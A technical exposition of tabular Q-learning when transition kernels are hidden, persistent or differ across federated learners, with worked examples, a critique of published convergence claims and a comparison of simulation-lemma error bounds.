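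The success rate of repairs also depends on how often the operator attempts them, even when the machine itself is the same. An operator who repairs a broken machine 10% of the time sees 72.7% of repairs succeed, because the machine often stays broken long after the disturbance has gone. An operator who always repairs sees 40% succeed, because the machine is then broken only when the disturbance was present a step earlier.

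In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges to the same Q-table under any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Sinha and Mahajan stress that this is no longer true when the learner's state leaves out something relevant. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove the corresponding result for a variant that uses a smoothed maximum, as many practical algorithms do to encourage exploration. They tested the variant on a problem with four hidden states, two observations and two actions. Over 25 runs of 100,000 steps each, the Q-table entries settled at the values predicted from the visit weights.

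Their derivation also simplifies if the behaviour policy chooses its action from the visible state alone. The action then reveals nothing further about the hidden candidate, so μ(i|s,a) is the same for every action in s. Changing the policy in one state can still alter the weights in all states, because it alters when and how the learner reaches them.

Rewards must be averaged with the same weights, so the limit now depends on which reward belongs to which kernel. Suppose the reward for staying is 1.4 when p = 0.5 and 0.6 when p = 0.9, with one draw per episode and a learner that always stays. Five sixths of the visits have reward 0.6, so r* is 0.733 and the limit is 2.933. With the rewards swapped, r* is 1.267 and the limit is 5.067. Under fresh draws, both pairings gave 2.703.

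### One draw per episode, with the option to cash out

Now suppose the second action, cashing out, is available again. It gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, and the behaviour policy takes it with a fixed probability c at each step. An episode then continues with probability (1 − c)p, and the expected number of decisions to stay is proportional to 1/(1 − (1 − c)p). Frequent cashing out shortens the long episodes and makes the two candidates' shares more equal.

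| Chance of cashing out at each step | Share of decisions to stay made under p = 0.9 | P* of continuing | Limit of Q(stay) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 4.000 | stay |
| 0.10 | 0.743 | 0.797 | 3.541 | stay |
| 0.50 | 0.577 | 0.731 | 2.973 | cash out |
| close to 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 2.890 | cash out |

The greedy action changes when c passes about 0.405. Since the draw now lasts for the whole episode, always staying earns the average of values, 3.541, and cashing out at once earns 3, so staying is the better policy at every exploration rate. But if the learner explores by cashing out half the time, its greedy action is to cash out, and more data will not correct this. Its estimate for staying is wrong by 0.568, and its greedy policy earns 0.541 less per episode than always staying.

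The learner that almost never cashes out picks the right action, but its value of 4.0 is too high for the start of an episode and too low for a typical visit. Most visits come late in long episodes, and the return that follows a visit averages (1/6) × 1.818 + (5/6) × 5.263 = 4.689. The value is too high at the start of an episode because the visit-weighted kernel gives too much weight to p = 0.9 there. It is too low for a typical visit because the kernel treats every future step as a new draw with those weights, when p stays the same throughout an episode.

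At c = 0.10 the limit equals the average of values exactly, and the reason is the discount factor. Let Dᵢ be the discounted number of visits to state 1 under candidate i when the learner always stays, so that a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The first visit counts 1, and the rest count γpᵢDᵢ in total:

Dᵢ = 1 + γpᵢDᵢ.

Averaging over the candidates with weights wᵢ gives D̄ = 1 + γ Σ wᵢpᵢDᵢ. If P* is the average of the pᵢ with weights proportional to wᵢDᵢ, the sum equals P*D̄, so D̄ = 1/(1 − γP*), which is the value that Q-learning computes from P*. Each visit gives a reward of 1, so D̄ is also the average of the candidates' values. Q-learning's value therefore equals this average whenever the learner's visit shares equal the discounted visit shares.

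A behaviour policy that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step produces exactly those shares. Its probability of reaching step t contains the factor γᵗ, so stopping scales down the visit counts by the same factor that discounting applies to the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the policy stops with probability 0.1 at each step.

With many states, the same algebra still gives the correct value of a fixed policy from the start of an episode, if the learner follows that policy and stops at random with probability 1 − γ. Later values can still be wrong. After one survived step, the true expected return from staying has risen to 4.033, but the table still has 3.541. Q-learning may also miss the best policy, because its maximum may switch to actions whose visit shares the behaviour policy did not match.

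So far the behaviour policy has been fixed. In practice it often depends on the Q-table, usually taking the greedy action and occasionally another. The Q-table and the visit shares then determine each other, and there can be more than one consistent outcome. Suppose the learner takes the non-greedy action 10% of the time. If staying is greedy, the table above gives 3.541 for staying, which keeps it greedy. If cashing out is greedy, the learner stays only 10% of the time, P* is 0.704 and the entry for staying tends to 2.902, which keeps cashing out greedy. Starting values and early luck can decide which outcome a run reaches. With fresh draws, the entry for staying would tend to 2.89 in both cases.

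This is why the theorem requires more of the behaviour policy than the classical one does. Kara and Yüksel note that even for an ordinary MDP, their argument restricts exploration in a way the standard proof does not. A policy that keeps changing could prevent the frequencies from converging.

### Holding an action, and remembering more

One remedy is to change how the learner explores. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, study learners that cannot tell certain states apart. In their algorithm, Committed Q-learning, the behaviour policy picks an action when the observation changes and repeats it until the observation changes again. They tested it in a corridor whose cells look identical, where the optimal policy is to walk right at every step. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while Committed Q-learning quickly found the optimal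 policy.

Their method has no discount factor, but a 10% chance that the episode ends at each step can replace it. In the one-state process, a committed learner decides once per episode whether to stay or cash out. All decisions to stay therefore come from episodes in which it stays throughout, which average 1.818 visits under p = 0.5 and 5.263 under p = 0.9. The limit is 3.541 regardless of how many episodes begin with cashing out, so the exploration rate no longer affects the recommendation.

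Commitment works in this example because every episode enters state 1 with an even chance of either candidate. Other environments have several ways of entering a group of look-alike states, and the learner then averages over them according to how often it uses each. Eberhard and colleagues prove that their algorithm still finds the best memoryless policy if changing the mixture of entrances would not change which policy is best. Without such a condition, convergence alone guarantees little. They describe an environment in which the right choice at one place requires the group's value to be above zero and the right choice at another requires it to be below zero, so no single value can lead to both.

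The other remedy is to give the learner more information. In the machine example, Kara and Yüksel found that a learner that sees only the current state repairs the machine whenever it is broken, at a simulated cost of about 1.66. When they added the previous state, it learned to repair the machine only when it had been broken for two steps in a row, and the cost fell to about 1.59. If the machine has just broken down, the disturbance was present a step ago, so an immediate repair has only a 40% chance of working and it is better to wait.

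A Q-table can also miss good policies because its greedy policy always takes the same action in the same state. With hidden states, a policy that changes over time can do better, which motivates *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024). Randomising can help too. Sinha and Mahajan give a three-state example with no observations in which the best unchanging policy chooses randomly between two actions, taking one of them about 39% of the time.

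### The claim that Markov switching leads to the mean kernel

Amiri and Magnússon reach a different conclusion about persistent draws. In their model, the hidden mode follows a Markov chain, and the current mode determines the reward and the kernel for the next transition. The chain spends a long-run share π(e) of its time in mode e. Each state s has a true value v(s,e) for each starting mode e, and Amiri and Magnússon define the value of s as the average of these values weighted by π(e), Σₑ π(e)v(s,e).

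They then give the closed form of this average under a fixed policy as (I − γ Σ π(e)Pₑ)⁻¹ r̄, where Pₑ is the transition matrix in mode e and r̄ is the mean reward. This is the value under the mean kernel. They also state that temporal-difference learning, the counterpart of Q-learning for a fixed policy, converges to this value, and that Q-learning converges to the averaged fixed point if every combination of state, action and mode recurs infinitely often. The only conditions they place on the mode chain are that it be irreducible and aperiodic.

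If these theorems were correct as stated, neither the kernel's persistence nor the behaviour policy would affect the limit. But the proofs treat several quantities as independent when persistence makes them dependent.

The proof of the closed form assumes that the next mode and the next state are independent given the current state, because the next state depends only on the current mode. But the current mode also influences the next mode. If the next mode is "sticky", the current one probably was too, and that changes the probabilities of the next state.

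The proof for temporal-difference learning assumes that the current state and the current mode are independent in the long run, because a mode affects only the next state. But the previous mode affected the current state, and a persistent mode resembles the previous one, so the current state and mode can be dependent.

For Q-learning, the proof assumes that the noise has mean zero given the whole history, with the expected next value computed under the mean kernel. Persistent draws break this condition. All three steps are valid for fresh draws. The theorems' conclusions also hold if the modes change only the rewards and the behaviour policy cannot see them, because the visible state then gives no information about the mode.

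Two examples show that the theorems' conclusions can fail even when their assumptions hold. Both examples have two states, one action and two equally common modes, with reward 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the mode switches with probability 0.1 per step, so each mode lasts ten steps on average.

In example A, the next state does not depend on the current one. It is state 1 with probability 0.9 in the first mode and 0.1 in the second. In example B, the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 in the first mode and 0.1 in the second. Under the mean kernel, the process in both examples moves to each state with probability 0.5, which gives values of 5.5 and 4.5.

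| | Values under the mean kernel | Learner's limit | True values averaged over modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5.927 and 4.073 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Example B | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5.854 and 4.146 |

In example A, if the current state is 1, the previous mode was the first with probability 0.9. The mode may have switched since, so the current mode is the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. State 1 is therefore followed by state 1 with frequency 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, and by symmetry state 2 is followed by state 1 with frequency 0.244. The difference between the two values satisfies d = 1 + 0.9 × (0.756 − 0.244)d, so d = 1.855. The rewards in the two states sum to 1, so the values sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the values are 5.927 and 4.073.

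The closed form happens to be right in example A because the current state affects only the immediate reward, so its link with the mode cancels out of the average. The convergence theorems are wrong, because the learner does not converge to 5.5 and 4.5. The learner's limit also differs from the true expected return in the run, which is 6.323 after a typical visit to state 1, since the favourable mode is likely to last.

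The reverse happens in Example B. Swapping the names of the states leaves the dynamics unchanged, so being in a given state is no evidence of either mode, and the visit weights are equal. Kara and Yüksel's theorem confirms that the learner converges to the mean kernel's values, even though the noise condition fails. However, the closed form does not give the intended average.

To compute that average, let d₁ and d₂ be the advantage of starting in state 1 when the initial mode is the first or the second:

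d₁ = 1 + 0.72(0.9d₁ + 0.1d₂) and d₂ = 1 − 0.72(0.1d₁ + 0.9d₂).

The factor 0.72 is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1). The solution is d₁ = 2.939 and d₂ = 0.478, with mean 1.709, so the true averages are 5.854 and 4.146. In the first mode, the process tends to keep any initial advantage for many steps. The mean kernel doesn't capture this persistence, because under it the next state doesn't depend on the starting state.

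The limit also depends on how often the mode switches. In example A, the learner's limit for state 1 is 5.5 if the mode switches with probability 0.5, which is equivalent to drawing the mode afresh at each step. The limit rises to 5.565 at probability 0.4, 5.927 at 0.1 and 6.148 at 0.01, and approaches 6.179 as the probability approaches zero. If the mode never switches, the limit is 9.1 in some runs and 1.9 in others. If it switches very rarely, the limit is still near 6.179, but a run must cover many switches to get close to it. With a constant step size and modes that last tens of thousands of steps, the table would follow the current mode.

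Amiri and Magnússon support their theorems with a simulation of the radio transmitter, which chooses among 11 frequency bands. Its 11 states are modulation schemes, which trade data rate against resistance to noise, and the discount factor is 0.97. Temporal-difference learning settled close to the closed form over ten runs, and the distance between the learned Q-table and the averaged fixed point shrank during training.

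The setup in their supplement makes this a weak test of the disputed point. Channel conditions hardly persist. An excellent channel stays excellent for another step with probability 0.44, and the probabilities for good, fair and poor channels are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.20. Conditions are not quite independent from step to step, since an excellent channel follows a fair one with probability 0.66 and a poor one with probability 0.18. But a successful transmission leaves the modulation scheme unchanged, and in most bands success is more likely than failure. The current scheme therefore mostly reflects channel conditions from several steps back, which carry little information about the present one. The visit weights should then be close to the long-run mode shares, so the two candidate limits should be close to each other.

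A small difference would also have been hard to see because the temporal-difference run used a constant step size of 0.01, which kept its estimates fluctuating around their mean. Amiri and Magnússon attribute the remaining error to these fluctuations. Their policy-iteration experiment could not reveal an error in the closed form because it took its values from that formula. They did not compare the learned tables with the visit-weighted limit or with returns measured directly in the switching environment. Either comparison would have distinguished the two accounts if the modes had lasted ten steps instead of one or two.

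## Several learners with different kernels that average their tables

Federated Q-learning divides the work among K learners, such as smart home devices or connected vehicles. Learner k has its own kernel Pₖ and updates its table E times using its own data. A server then averages the K tables entry by entry, and all learners start the next round from this common table. Although each learner's kernel never changes, the common table can converge to the averaged fixed point, depending on E and the step size α.

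With E = 1 the agreement is exact, provided every learner updates every state-action pair at each step. All learners then hold the same table Q when they update, and the average of their new tables is

(1/K) Σₖ [(1 − α)Q + αTₖQ] = (1 − α)Q + αT̄Q.

Averaging the tables amounts to one update under the mean kernel with equal weights. If the learners sample next states instead of computing expectations, the average target still has mean T̄Q. The noise is slightly smaller than with freshly drawn kernels, because the mix of kernels is the same at every step. If half of the K learners have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.9, the share of processes that continue has variance 0.17/K, compared with 0.21/K for fresh draws.

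At the other extreme, the learners never communicate and the server averages their finished tables. In the one-state process without cashing out, the values 1.818 and 5.263 average to 3.541. With the cash-out option, the two entries for staying are 2.35 and 5.263, which average to 3.807. The first is the value of staying for one step and then cashing out, and the second is the value of staying forever, so a policy could achieve 3.807 only if its actions could depend on which kernel it faced.

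### How the limit moves between the extremes

In the one-state process without cashing out, an exact local update changes V by α[1 − (1 − γp)V]. Over a round of E updates, a learner closes the following fraction of the gap between the common entry and its own value:

g(p) = 1 − [1 − α(1 − γp)]ᴱ.

The average stops changing when the two learners' movements cancel, which happens at

V = [1.818 g(0.5) + 5.263 g(0.9)] / [g(0.5) + g(0.9)].

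The limit is therefore a weighted average of the learners' own values. In a short round with small steps, the learner with p = 0.5 closes the gap to its own value almost three times as fast as the other learner, and the limit is 2.703. In a very long round both learners reach their own values, so the weights are equal and the limit is 3.541.

| Step size | E = 1 | E = 2 | E = 10 | E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
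| 1 | 2.703 | 2.856 | 3.429 | 3.541 |
| 0.5 | 2.703 | 2.770 | 3.185 | 3.541 |
| 0.1 | 2.703 | 2.715 | 2.810 | 3.407 |
| 0.01 | 2.703 | 2.704 | 2.713 | 2.817 |

When α(E − 1) is small, the bias is about 0.118 × α(E − 1). It arises because each learner applies its own kernel repeatedly between averagings. At step size 1 and E = 2, it comes from the gap noted earlier between the two-step survival chances, 0.53 and 0.49.

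Smaller steps reduce the bias because the tables drift apart during a round by an amount proportional to α(E − 1). This disturbs each later update by an amount proportional to α²(E − 1), while the pull towards the averaged fixed point is proportional to α times the remaining error. The two balance when the error is proportional to α(E − 1). This error persists however long the run is if the step size is constant, but disappears if the step size shrinks to zero.

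With the cash-out option, changing only the averaging interval can change the greedy action. At step size 1, the entry for staying is 2.89 for E = 1 and 3.095 for E = 2, so the greedy action changes from cashing out to staying. The biased table happens to give the better policy here, since always staying earns 3.541 on average over the two environments. At step size 0.5 and E = 2, the entry is 2.940, so the greedy action is still to cash out. At step size 0.01 and E = 10, there is no bias, because neither learner's entry reaches 3 within a round, so both have constant targets and close the same fraction of their gaps.

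### QAvg and its convergence rate

Jin and colleagues introduced this algorithm for learners with different kernels under the name QAvg. They call the MDP with the mean kernel the "imaginary environment", because it need not be any learner's actual environment. Their analysis assumes that each learner knows its own transition probabilities, so the local updates are exact, as in the table above. With step size 2/((1 − γ)(t + E)) at iteration t, they prove that no entry of the average table differs from the averaged fixed point by more than

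16γE / ((1 − γ)³(t + E)).

In the proof, the pull multiplies the error by at most 1 − (1 − γ)α in one update, and the drift adds at most γα times the average distance between the local tables and their mean. That distance is at most 4α(E − 1)/(1 − γ), since no learner can move far in E − 1 small steps. The added term is therefore of order α², so step sizes that shrink like 1/t give an error that shrinks like 1/t.

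The constant is very conservative. With γ = 0.9 and E = 10, the bound is 144,000/(t + 10). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 10, and the bound falls below that only after about 14,400 iterations. In the one-state process, the actual error with these steps falls like 25/t. The step-size formula exceeds 1 while t + E is below 20, so the step size should be capped at 1. The supplement's derivation ends with E − 1 in place of E, but with E = 1 that would imply zero error from the start, so the bound should use E.

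In a test on gridworlds with different wind strengths, QAvg reached an average return of 129.55 for every E from 1 to 16, and 129.12 when the learners never communicated. Larger E slowed convergence. These results agree with the theorem, but returns are a coarse check on the table because a bias that changes no greedy action does not affect them. Jin and colleagues also bound the gap between the mean kernel's values and the average of values, and show that the policy with the best average can depend on the start state.

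### Sampled updates

Wang and colleagues replaced the known probabilities with samples. In their version, each learner has a simulator of its own environment and draws one next state for every state-action pair at each iteration. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant step size α, they prove that after T iterations the largest error is, with high probability, at most the sum of three terms:

- 4/(1 − γ)² × exp(−½√((1 − γ)αT)), from the starting table;
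- 14γ²/(1 − γ)² × α(E − 1)κ, from the differences between kernels;
- 16/(1 − γ)² × √(αL/K), from sampling noise.

Here L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the table, the number of learners, the length of the run and the required confidence. The result requires α ≤ 1/E and α(E − 1) ≤ min{(1 − γ)/(4γ), 1/K}. If α shrinks as the planned run gets longer, but more slowly than 1/T, all three terms tend to zero.

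The paper measures how much the kernels differ by κ, which it defines as the largest difference in any single entry between a learner's row and the mean kernel's row. In the one-state process this is 0.2. But the paper also reports κ = 1.2 for its test environments, which is impossible under this definition because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The proof also needs the L1 distance, because rows can be close in every entry and still give very different expected next values. If two rows differ by 0.01 at each of 100 next states, their expected next values can differ by half the full range of values. The theorem makes sense if κ is the spread δ, which is 0.4 in the one-state process.

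The second and third terms determine whether more learners help. To get each term below a third of a target error ε, the step size must satisfy two limits:

- for noise, α ≤ ε²K(1 − γ)⁴/(2304L);
- for kernel differences, α ≤ ε(1 − γ)²/(42γ²κ(E − 1)).

The two limits are equal when K(E − 1) is about 55L/(κγ²ε(1 − γ)²). Below this threshold, noise limits the step size. Extra learners then allow larger steps, and the number of iterations scales as 1/(K(1 − γ)⁵ε²), up to logarithms, so doubling K halves the length of the run. Above the threshold, kernel differences limit the step size and the number of iterations scales as κE/((1 − γ)³ε), so extra learners no longer shorten the run and longer rounds lengthen it.

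For γ = 0.9, κ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 170,000 × L. It comes from two loose upper bounds, so its scaling is more useful than its value. The threshold rises as ε shrinks, because sampling noise is the harder problem when high accuracy is required.

### A limit on what constant steps can achieve

Wang and colleagues also prove that the slowdown occurs in an example with two states and one action, so it is not just a product of loose inequalities. In half the environments the process always stays in its current state, and in the other half it always switches. The tables start at zero and the step size is constant. For any E of at least 2 and a long enough run, the error is at least a constant times E/((1 − γ)T).

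The error in this example has two parts. One is the error in the average of the two states' values, which is multiplied by 1 − (1 − γ)α at each iteration, so it shrinks slowly when α is small. The other is the error in the difference between the two values, where the local updates leave a bias that grows with αE. The first part is too large when α is below log(T/E)/((1 − γ)T), and the second is too large when α is above it.

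T/E is the number of communication rounds, so the bound can also be stated as a minimum number of rounds. According to the summary of this result in *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026), the eventual rate may depend only on the number of rounds, and extra local updates within each round cannot speed it up.

The result is narrower than this summary suggests. With γ = 0.9, the proof requires a run of about 43,000 iterations for E = 10 and 7 million for E = 2. The bound also holds only if the two states have different rewards. The theorem as printed allows equal rewards, but then every kernel gives the same values and a constant step size converges exponentially fast. The theorem doesn't cover step sizes that change during the run, although Wang and colleagues conjecture that these end up with similar errors.

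The example's transitions are deterministic, so it has no sampling noise. In a noisy environment with a fixed E and a step size chosen for the length of the run, the noise term falls like 1/√(KT), more slowly than E/T. The noise term therefore dominates in long runs, so extra learners help again. This is consistent with the threshold rising as ε shrinks.

### Why the error can fall and then rise

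In experiments, Wang and colleagues gave 20 learners different random 5 × 5 mazes, with four actions and γ = 0.99. They ran 20,000 iterations from a table of zeros, with an initial error of about 100. With E = 10 and constant step sizes from 0.05 to 0.9, the error fell quickly, rose again and levelled off. Larger steps and longer rounds gave higher final errors. When all learners had the same maze, the error did not rebound noticeably, and E made little difference.

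They conjecture that the starting error dominates the first phase and the kernel differences the second. The one-state process suggests why the error rises instead of levelling off. With α = 0.1 and E = 10, an entry that starts at 0 climbs towards 2.810 and passes the averaged fixed point on the way. After nine rounds it is 2.701, an error of 0.002, but the error then grows to 0.107. The tables in the mazes also start at zero, so they may overshoot in the same way.

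A smaller constant step of 1/√T, or about 0.007, avoided the rebound but reduced the error slowly, leaving it at about 24 at the end. Using a step of 0.05 for the first 5,550 iterations and 1/√T afterwards gave a final error of 2.75. Wang and colleagues switched steps when the error began to rise, which can be seen only when the correct table is known. They leave estimating that moment to future work.

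These runs show the predicted pattern but do not test the upper bound, because their step sizes are too large for the theorem. For γ = 0.99, the theorem requires α(E − 1) to be at most 0.0025, but a step size of 0.05 with E = 10 gives 0.45. Even the step size of 1/√T is too large to meet this condition.

### Learners that follow their own trajectories

The visit weights of the previous section disappear when simulators update every pair at once, but they return when each learner follows its own trajectory, even with E = 1. Let dₖ(s,a) be the share of learner k's steps spent at (s,a). The learner's average update to that entry is proportional to dₖ(s,a)[(TₖQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a)], so learners that visit the pair more often have more influence on its value.

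Suppose that restarting the one-state process takes one step. A learner with p = 0.5 then spends 2/3 of its steps in state 1, and one with p = 0.9 spends 10/11. With shrinking steps, the common entry tends to the solution of

(2/3)(1 − 0.55V) + (10/11)(1 − 0.19V) = 0,

which is 2.921, not 2.703.

In *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025) reach the same conclusion for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the values of the policy it is following. They tested it with two random ten-state environments, each assigned to half of the learners. The learned values soon came close to the predicted limit but stayed far from the averaged environment's solution. The bias from local updates became serious only at 10,000 updates per round.

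Their bound on that bias is proportional to the step size, to E − 1 and to the product of two measures of disagreement. If the learners have the same rewards, both measures are proportional to the differences between kernels, so halving the differences cuts the bound to a quarter. In the one-state process with α = 0.1 and E = 10, changing the values of p from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.8 also cuts the bias to about a quarter, from 0.107 to 0.026. The same change only halves Wang and colleagues' upper bound.

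*Parameter-free Optimal Rates for Nonlinear Semi-Norm Contractions with Applications to Q-Learning* (Naskar, Thoppe and Gupta, 2025) extends the theory to learners that maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The learners have different kernels and rewards, and they average their tables after every update. Without discounting, the one-step Bellman operator may not be a contraction, so each update simulates J steps, where J is at least the number of states. The paper measures the error by its span, the largest entry minus the smallest, because adding the same constant to every table entry leaves the policy unchanged.

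For N learners, the running average of the tables has an expected error of order 1/√(NT), up to logarithms. The step sizes, 1/(t + 1)^ν with ν between 1/2 and 1, can be set without knowing the transition probabilities. However, the limit is the fixed point of the averaged J-step operators, which generally differs from the solution for the mean kernel. Simulating J steps under one kernel has the same kind of effect as making J local updates at step size 1. The gap between the limit and each learner's own solution shrinks to zero as the learners' kernels and rewards become equal.

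Naskar and colleagues also give a result for the discounted case in which learners follow their own trajectories. They state that the limit is the fixed point of the equally weighted average of the Bellman operators, but their general theorem does not support this when the learners visit pairs at different rates. The theorem gives convergence to the fixed point of the average update, which includes the visit shares. In the example above, that fixed point is 2.921.

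### Choosing the interval and the step size

If averaging after every update is practical, E = 1 avoids the problem. Otherwise, the quantity to control is αE, which largely determines both the bias and the progress per round. In the one-state process, 10 updates of size 0.1 and 100 updates of size 0.01 both remove about 30% of the remaining error per round, and their limits are 2.810 and 2.817. The smaller steps use ten times as much data and give less noise. Reducing the bias therefore takes more rounds, whether the user shortens the rounds or shrinks the steps.

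Different kernels also change how the number of rounds depends on the required accuracy. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* (Woo, Joshi and Chi, 2023) studies learners that share one kernel. About K/(1 − γ) rounds are then enough, almost regardless of the target error, provided that simulators update every state-action pair at each step, there are many learners and the target error is small. With different kernels, α(E − 1) has to shrink in proportion to the target error, so halving that error takes about twice as many rounds.

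Large steps and long rounds are useful early in a run, when the starting error is much larger than the bias. Later, α has to shrink or the rounds have to become shorter. Lengthening the rounds over time reduces communication, but the bias then disappears only if αE still tends to zero. If α = 1/t and the round length E grows in proportion to t, αE stays constant and the bias remains.

A user can estimate the remaining bias by repeating the run with half the step size and the same E. With exact updates and E = 10, step sizes of 0.1 and 0.05 give limits of 2.810 and 2.756. Since the bias is nearly proportional to the step size, reducing the step size further toward zero would lower the limit by about another 0.053, to 2.703. With sampled updates, the user first has to average each table over many late rounds so that noise does not hide the difference.

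## How far the values can be wrong, given the spread of the candidates

The averaged fixed point is correct when a new candidate takes effect at every step. If a single candidate applies throughout, the averaged fixed point is wrong by an amount that depends on how far apart the candidates are. In the one-state process without cashing out, it is 2.703, which is 0.885 too high if p = 0.5 and 2.560 too low if p = 0.9. It is also 0.838 below the average of the candidates' values, 3.541. With the option to cash out, the policy that is optimal for the mean kernel is to cash out at once, which loses 2.263 of reward if p = 0.9.

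These errors shrink at different rates as the candidates approach each other. If the two values of p are 0.6 and 0.8, the errors against the single candidates fall to 0.529 and 0.869, and the lost reward falls to 0.571. The gap to the average of values falls much further, to 0.170.

### Distances between transition rows

The spread δ is an L1 distance. Total variation is half the L1 distance, and equals the largest difference in the probability that the two rows give to any set of next states. A third measure is the largest difference in the probability of any single next state. Between p = 0.5 and the mean of 0.7, the L1 distance is 0.4 and the other two are 0.2.

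Two rows at L1 distance δ share 1 − δ/2 of their probability. If the largest difference in any entry is m, the L1 distance is at least 2m, because the differences sum to zero, and at most nm, where n is the number of next states. In large problems, nm can be much larger than the L1 distance. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, compare an older error bound proportional to nm with their own, which uses the L1 distance. In their example, one row leads to one state with certainty and the other row to a different state. The L1 distance is 2 but nm is n, so with 1,000 states the older bound is 500 times as large.

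### The error against a single candidate

Fix a policy with reward vector r. Let P be its transition matrix under one candidate, P̄ its matrix under the mean kernel, and Δ = P − P̄. The two value functions satisfy V_P = r + γPV_P and V̄ = r + γP̄V̄. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V_P − V̄ = γP(V_P − V̄) + γΔV̄,

and solving for the difference gives

V_P − V̄ = γX_PΔV̄, where X_P = (I − γP)⁻¹.

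Pananjady and Wainwright (2020) start from the same identity in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning* to study kernels estimated from data. Each entry of X_P is the expected discounted number of visits to one state from another, and γΔV̄ is the one-step error from using the mean kernel at each state. The total error is therefore the sum of these one-step errors, weighted by the expected discounted visits.

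In the one-state process, the one-step error has magnitude 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.703 = 0.486 for both candidates. Multiplying it by the expected discounted number of visits to state 1 gives the size of the value error. When p = 0.9, there are 5.263 discounted visits and the error is 2.560. When p = 0.5, there are 1.818 and the error is 0.885. The mean kernel is equally far from both candidates, but the error is larger for the candidate that keeps the process in state 1 longer.

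A bound follows from the largest possible one-step error and the largest possible number of visits. The entries in a row of Δ sum to zero, so the row moves at most δ/2 of probability from some next states to others. The expected next value changes most if all of it moves from the state with the smallest value to the state with the largest. It therefore changes by at most (δ/2)·span(V̄), where the span is the largest entry of V̄ minus the smallest. The discounted visits in each row of X_P sum to 1/(1 − γ), so

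|V_P − V̄| ≤ γδ·span(V̄) / (2(1 − γ)) in every state.

The same bound holds for the optimal Q-tables, even if the candidates have different optimal policies. Let Q̄ be the fixed point of the averaged Bellman operator T̄, T_P a candidate's Bellman operator and Q_P that candidate's optimal table. Applying T_P instead of T̄ to Q̄ changes no entry by more than γ(δ/2)·span(V̄), where V̄ now holds the largest entry of Q̄ in each state. If D is the largest difference between Q̄ and Q_P, applying T_P to both tables gives results that differ by at most γD. So D ≤ γ(δ/2)·span(V̄) + γD, which rearranges to the bound above.

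In the example, the ended process has value 0, so the span is 2.703 and the bound is 0.9 × 0.4 × 2.703/0.2 = 4.87. The true errors are 2.560 and 0.885. The bound exceeds them only because it allows for 10 discounted visits to state 1. If the candidates are p = 0.6 and p = 1 instead, δ is still 0.4, but the process never ends under p = 1. The mean kernel's value is then 3.571 and the value under p = 1 is 10. The bound equals the true error of 6.429, so no smaller constant would be correct for all problems.

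A user can compute the span from the finished table, provided the run has converged to the averaged fixed point. If the candidates also differ in their rewards, the bound grows by the largest difference between a candidate's reward and the mean reward, divided by 1 − γ.

With persistent draws, the learner converges to the values of the visit-weighted kernel, and the same formula applies using those values and that kernel's distance from the candidate. This distance can exceed δ. For example, if there is one draw per episode and the learner always stays, the visit-weighted probability of continuing is 0.833, and the L1 distance from the candidate with p = 0.5 is 0.667.

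### Bounds without a value table

Before a run, a user may know only the discount factor, the spread and the range of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no span exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes γδ/(2(1 − γ)²). Researchers call this the simulation lemma. In the example, this bound is 18, although no value can exceed 10.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this is so loose. The standard proof allows the two processes to move apart by the same amount at every step, until they disagree about more than all of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two processes share. Each step preserves at least 1 − δ/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − δ/2)ᵗ remains. Only the part outside the overlap can differ in reward, so the values differ by at most

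1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ/2)).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.4, this is 10 − 3.571 = 6.429. Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight with a pair of processes of the same form as the running example. One stays in a rewarding state forever, and the other leaves it for a worthless state with probability δ/2 at each step. For δ = 0.4, these are p = 1 and p = 0.8, the case where the span-based bound was also exact. For very small δ, their bound agrees with the simulation lemma's. The simulation lemma's bound exceeds the largest possible value once δ passes 2(1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.22 for γ = 0.9 and 0.02 for γ = 0.99, while theirs never does.

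Another route leads to the same expression. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, work backwards from the end of a decision problem whose estimated probabilities have a total variation error of at most k. At each step an adversary can move probability k from the worst next state to the best, which creates an error of at most k times the largest possible value. Only the remaining 1 − k can carry forward errors from later steps. With f for the largest error and rewards between 0 and R,

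f ≤ γkR/(1 − γ) + γ(1 − k)f.

Solving for f with R = 1 and k = δ/2 gives Lobel and Parr's formula. Mastin and Jaillet's argument covers optimal values and allows the kernel and rewards to change from stage to stage. Lobel and Parr's argument covers any fixed policy and also allows for errors in the rewards.

| Bound on the error against one candidate | Information needed besides γ and δ | Value in the example |
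|---|---|---|
| Span-based bound | Span of the mean kernel's values | 4.87 |
| Lobel and Parr | Rewards between 0 and 1 | 6.43 |
| Simulation lemma | Rewards between 0 and 1 | 18 |
| Csáji and Monostori | Rewards between −1 and 1 | 36 |

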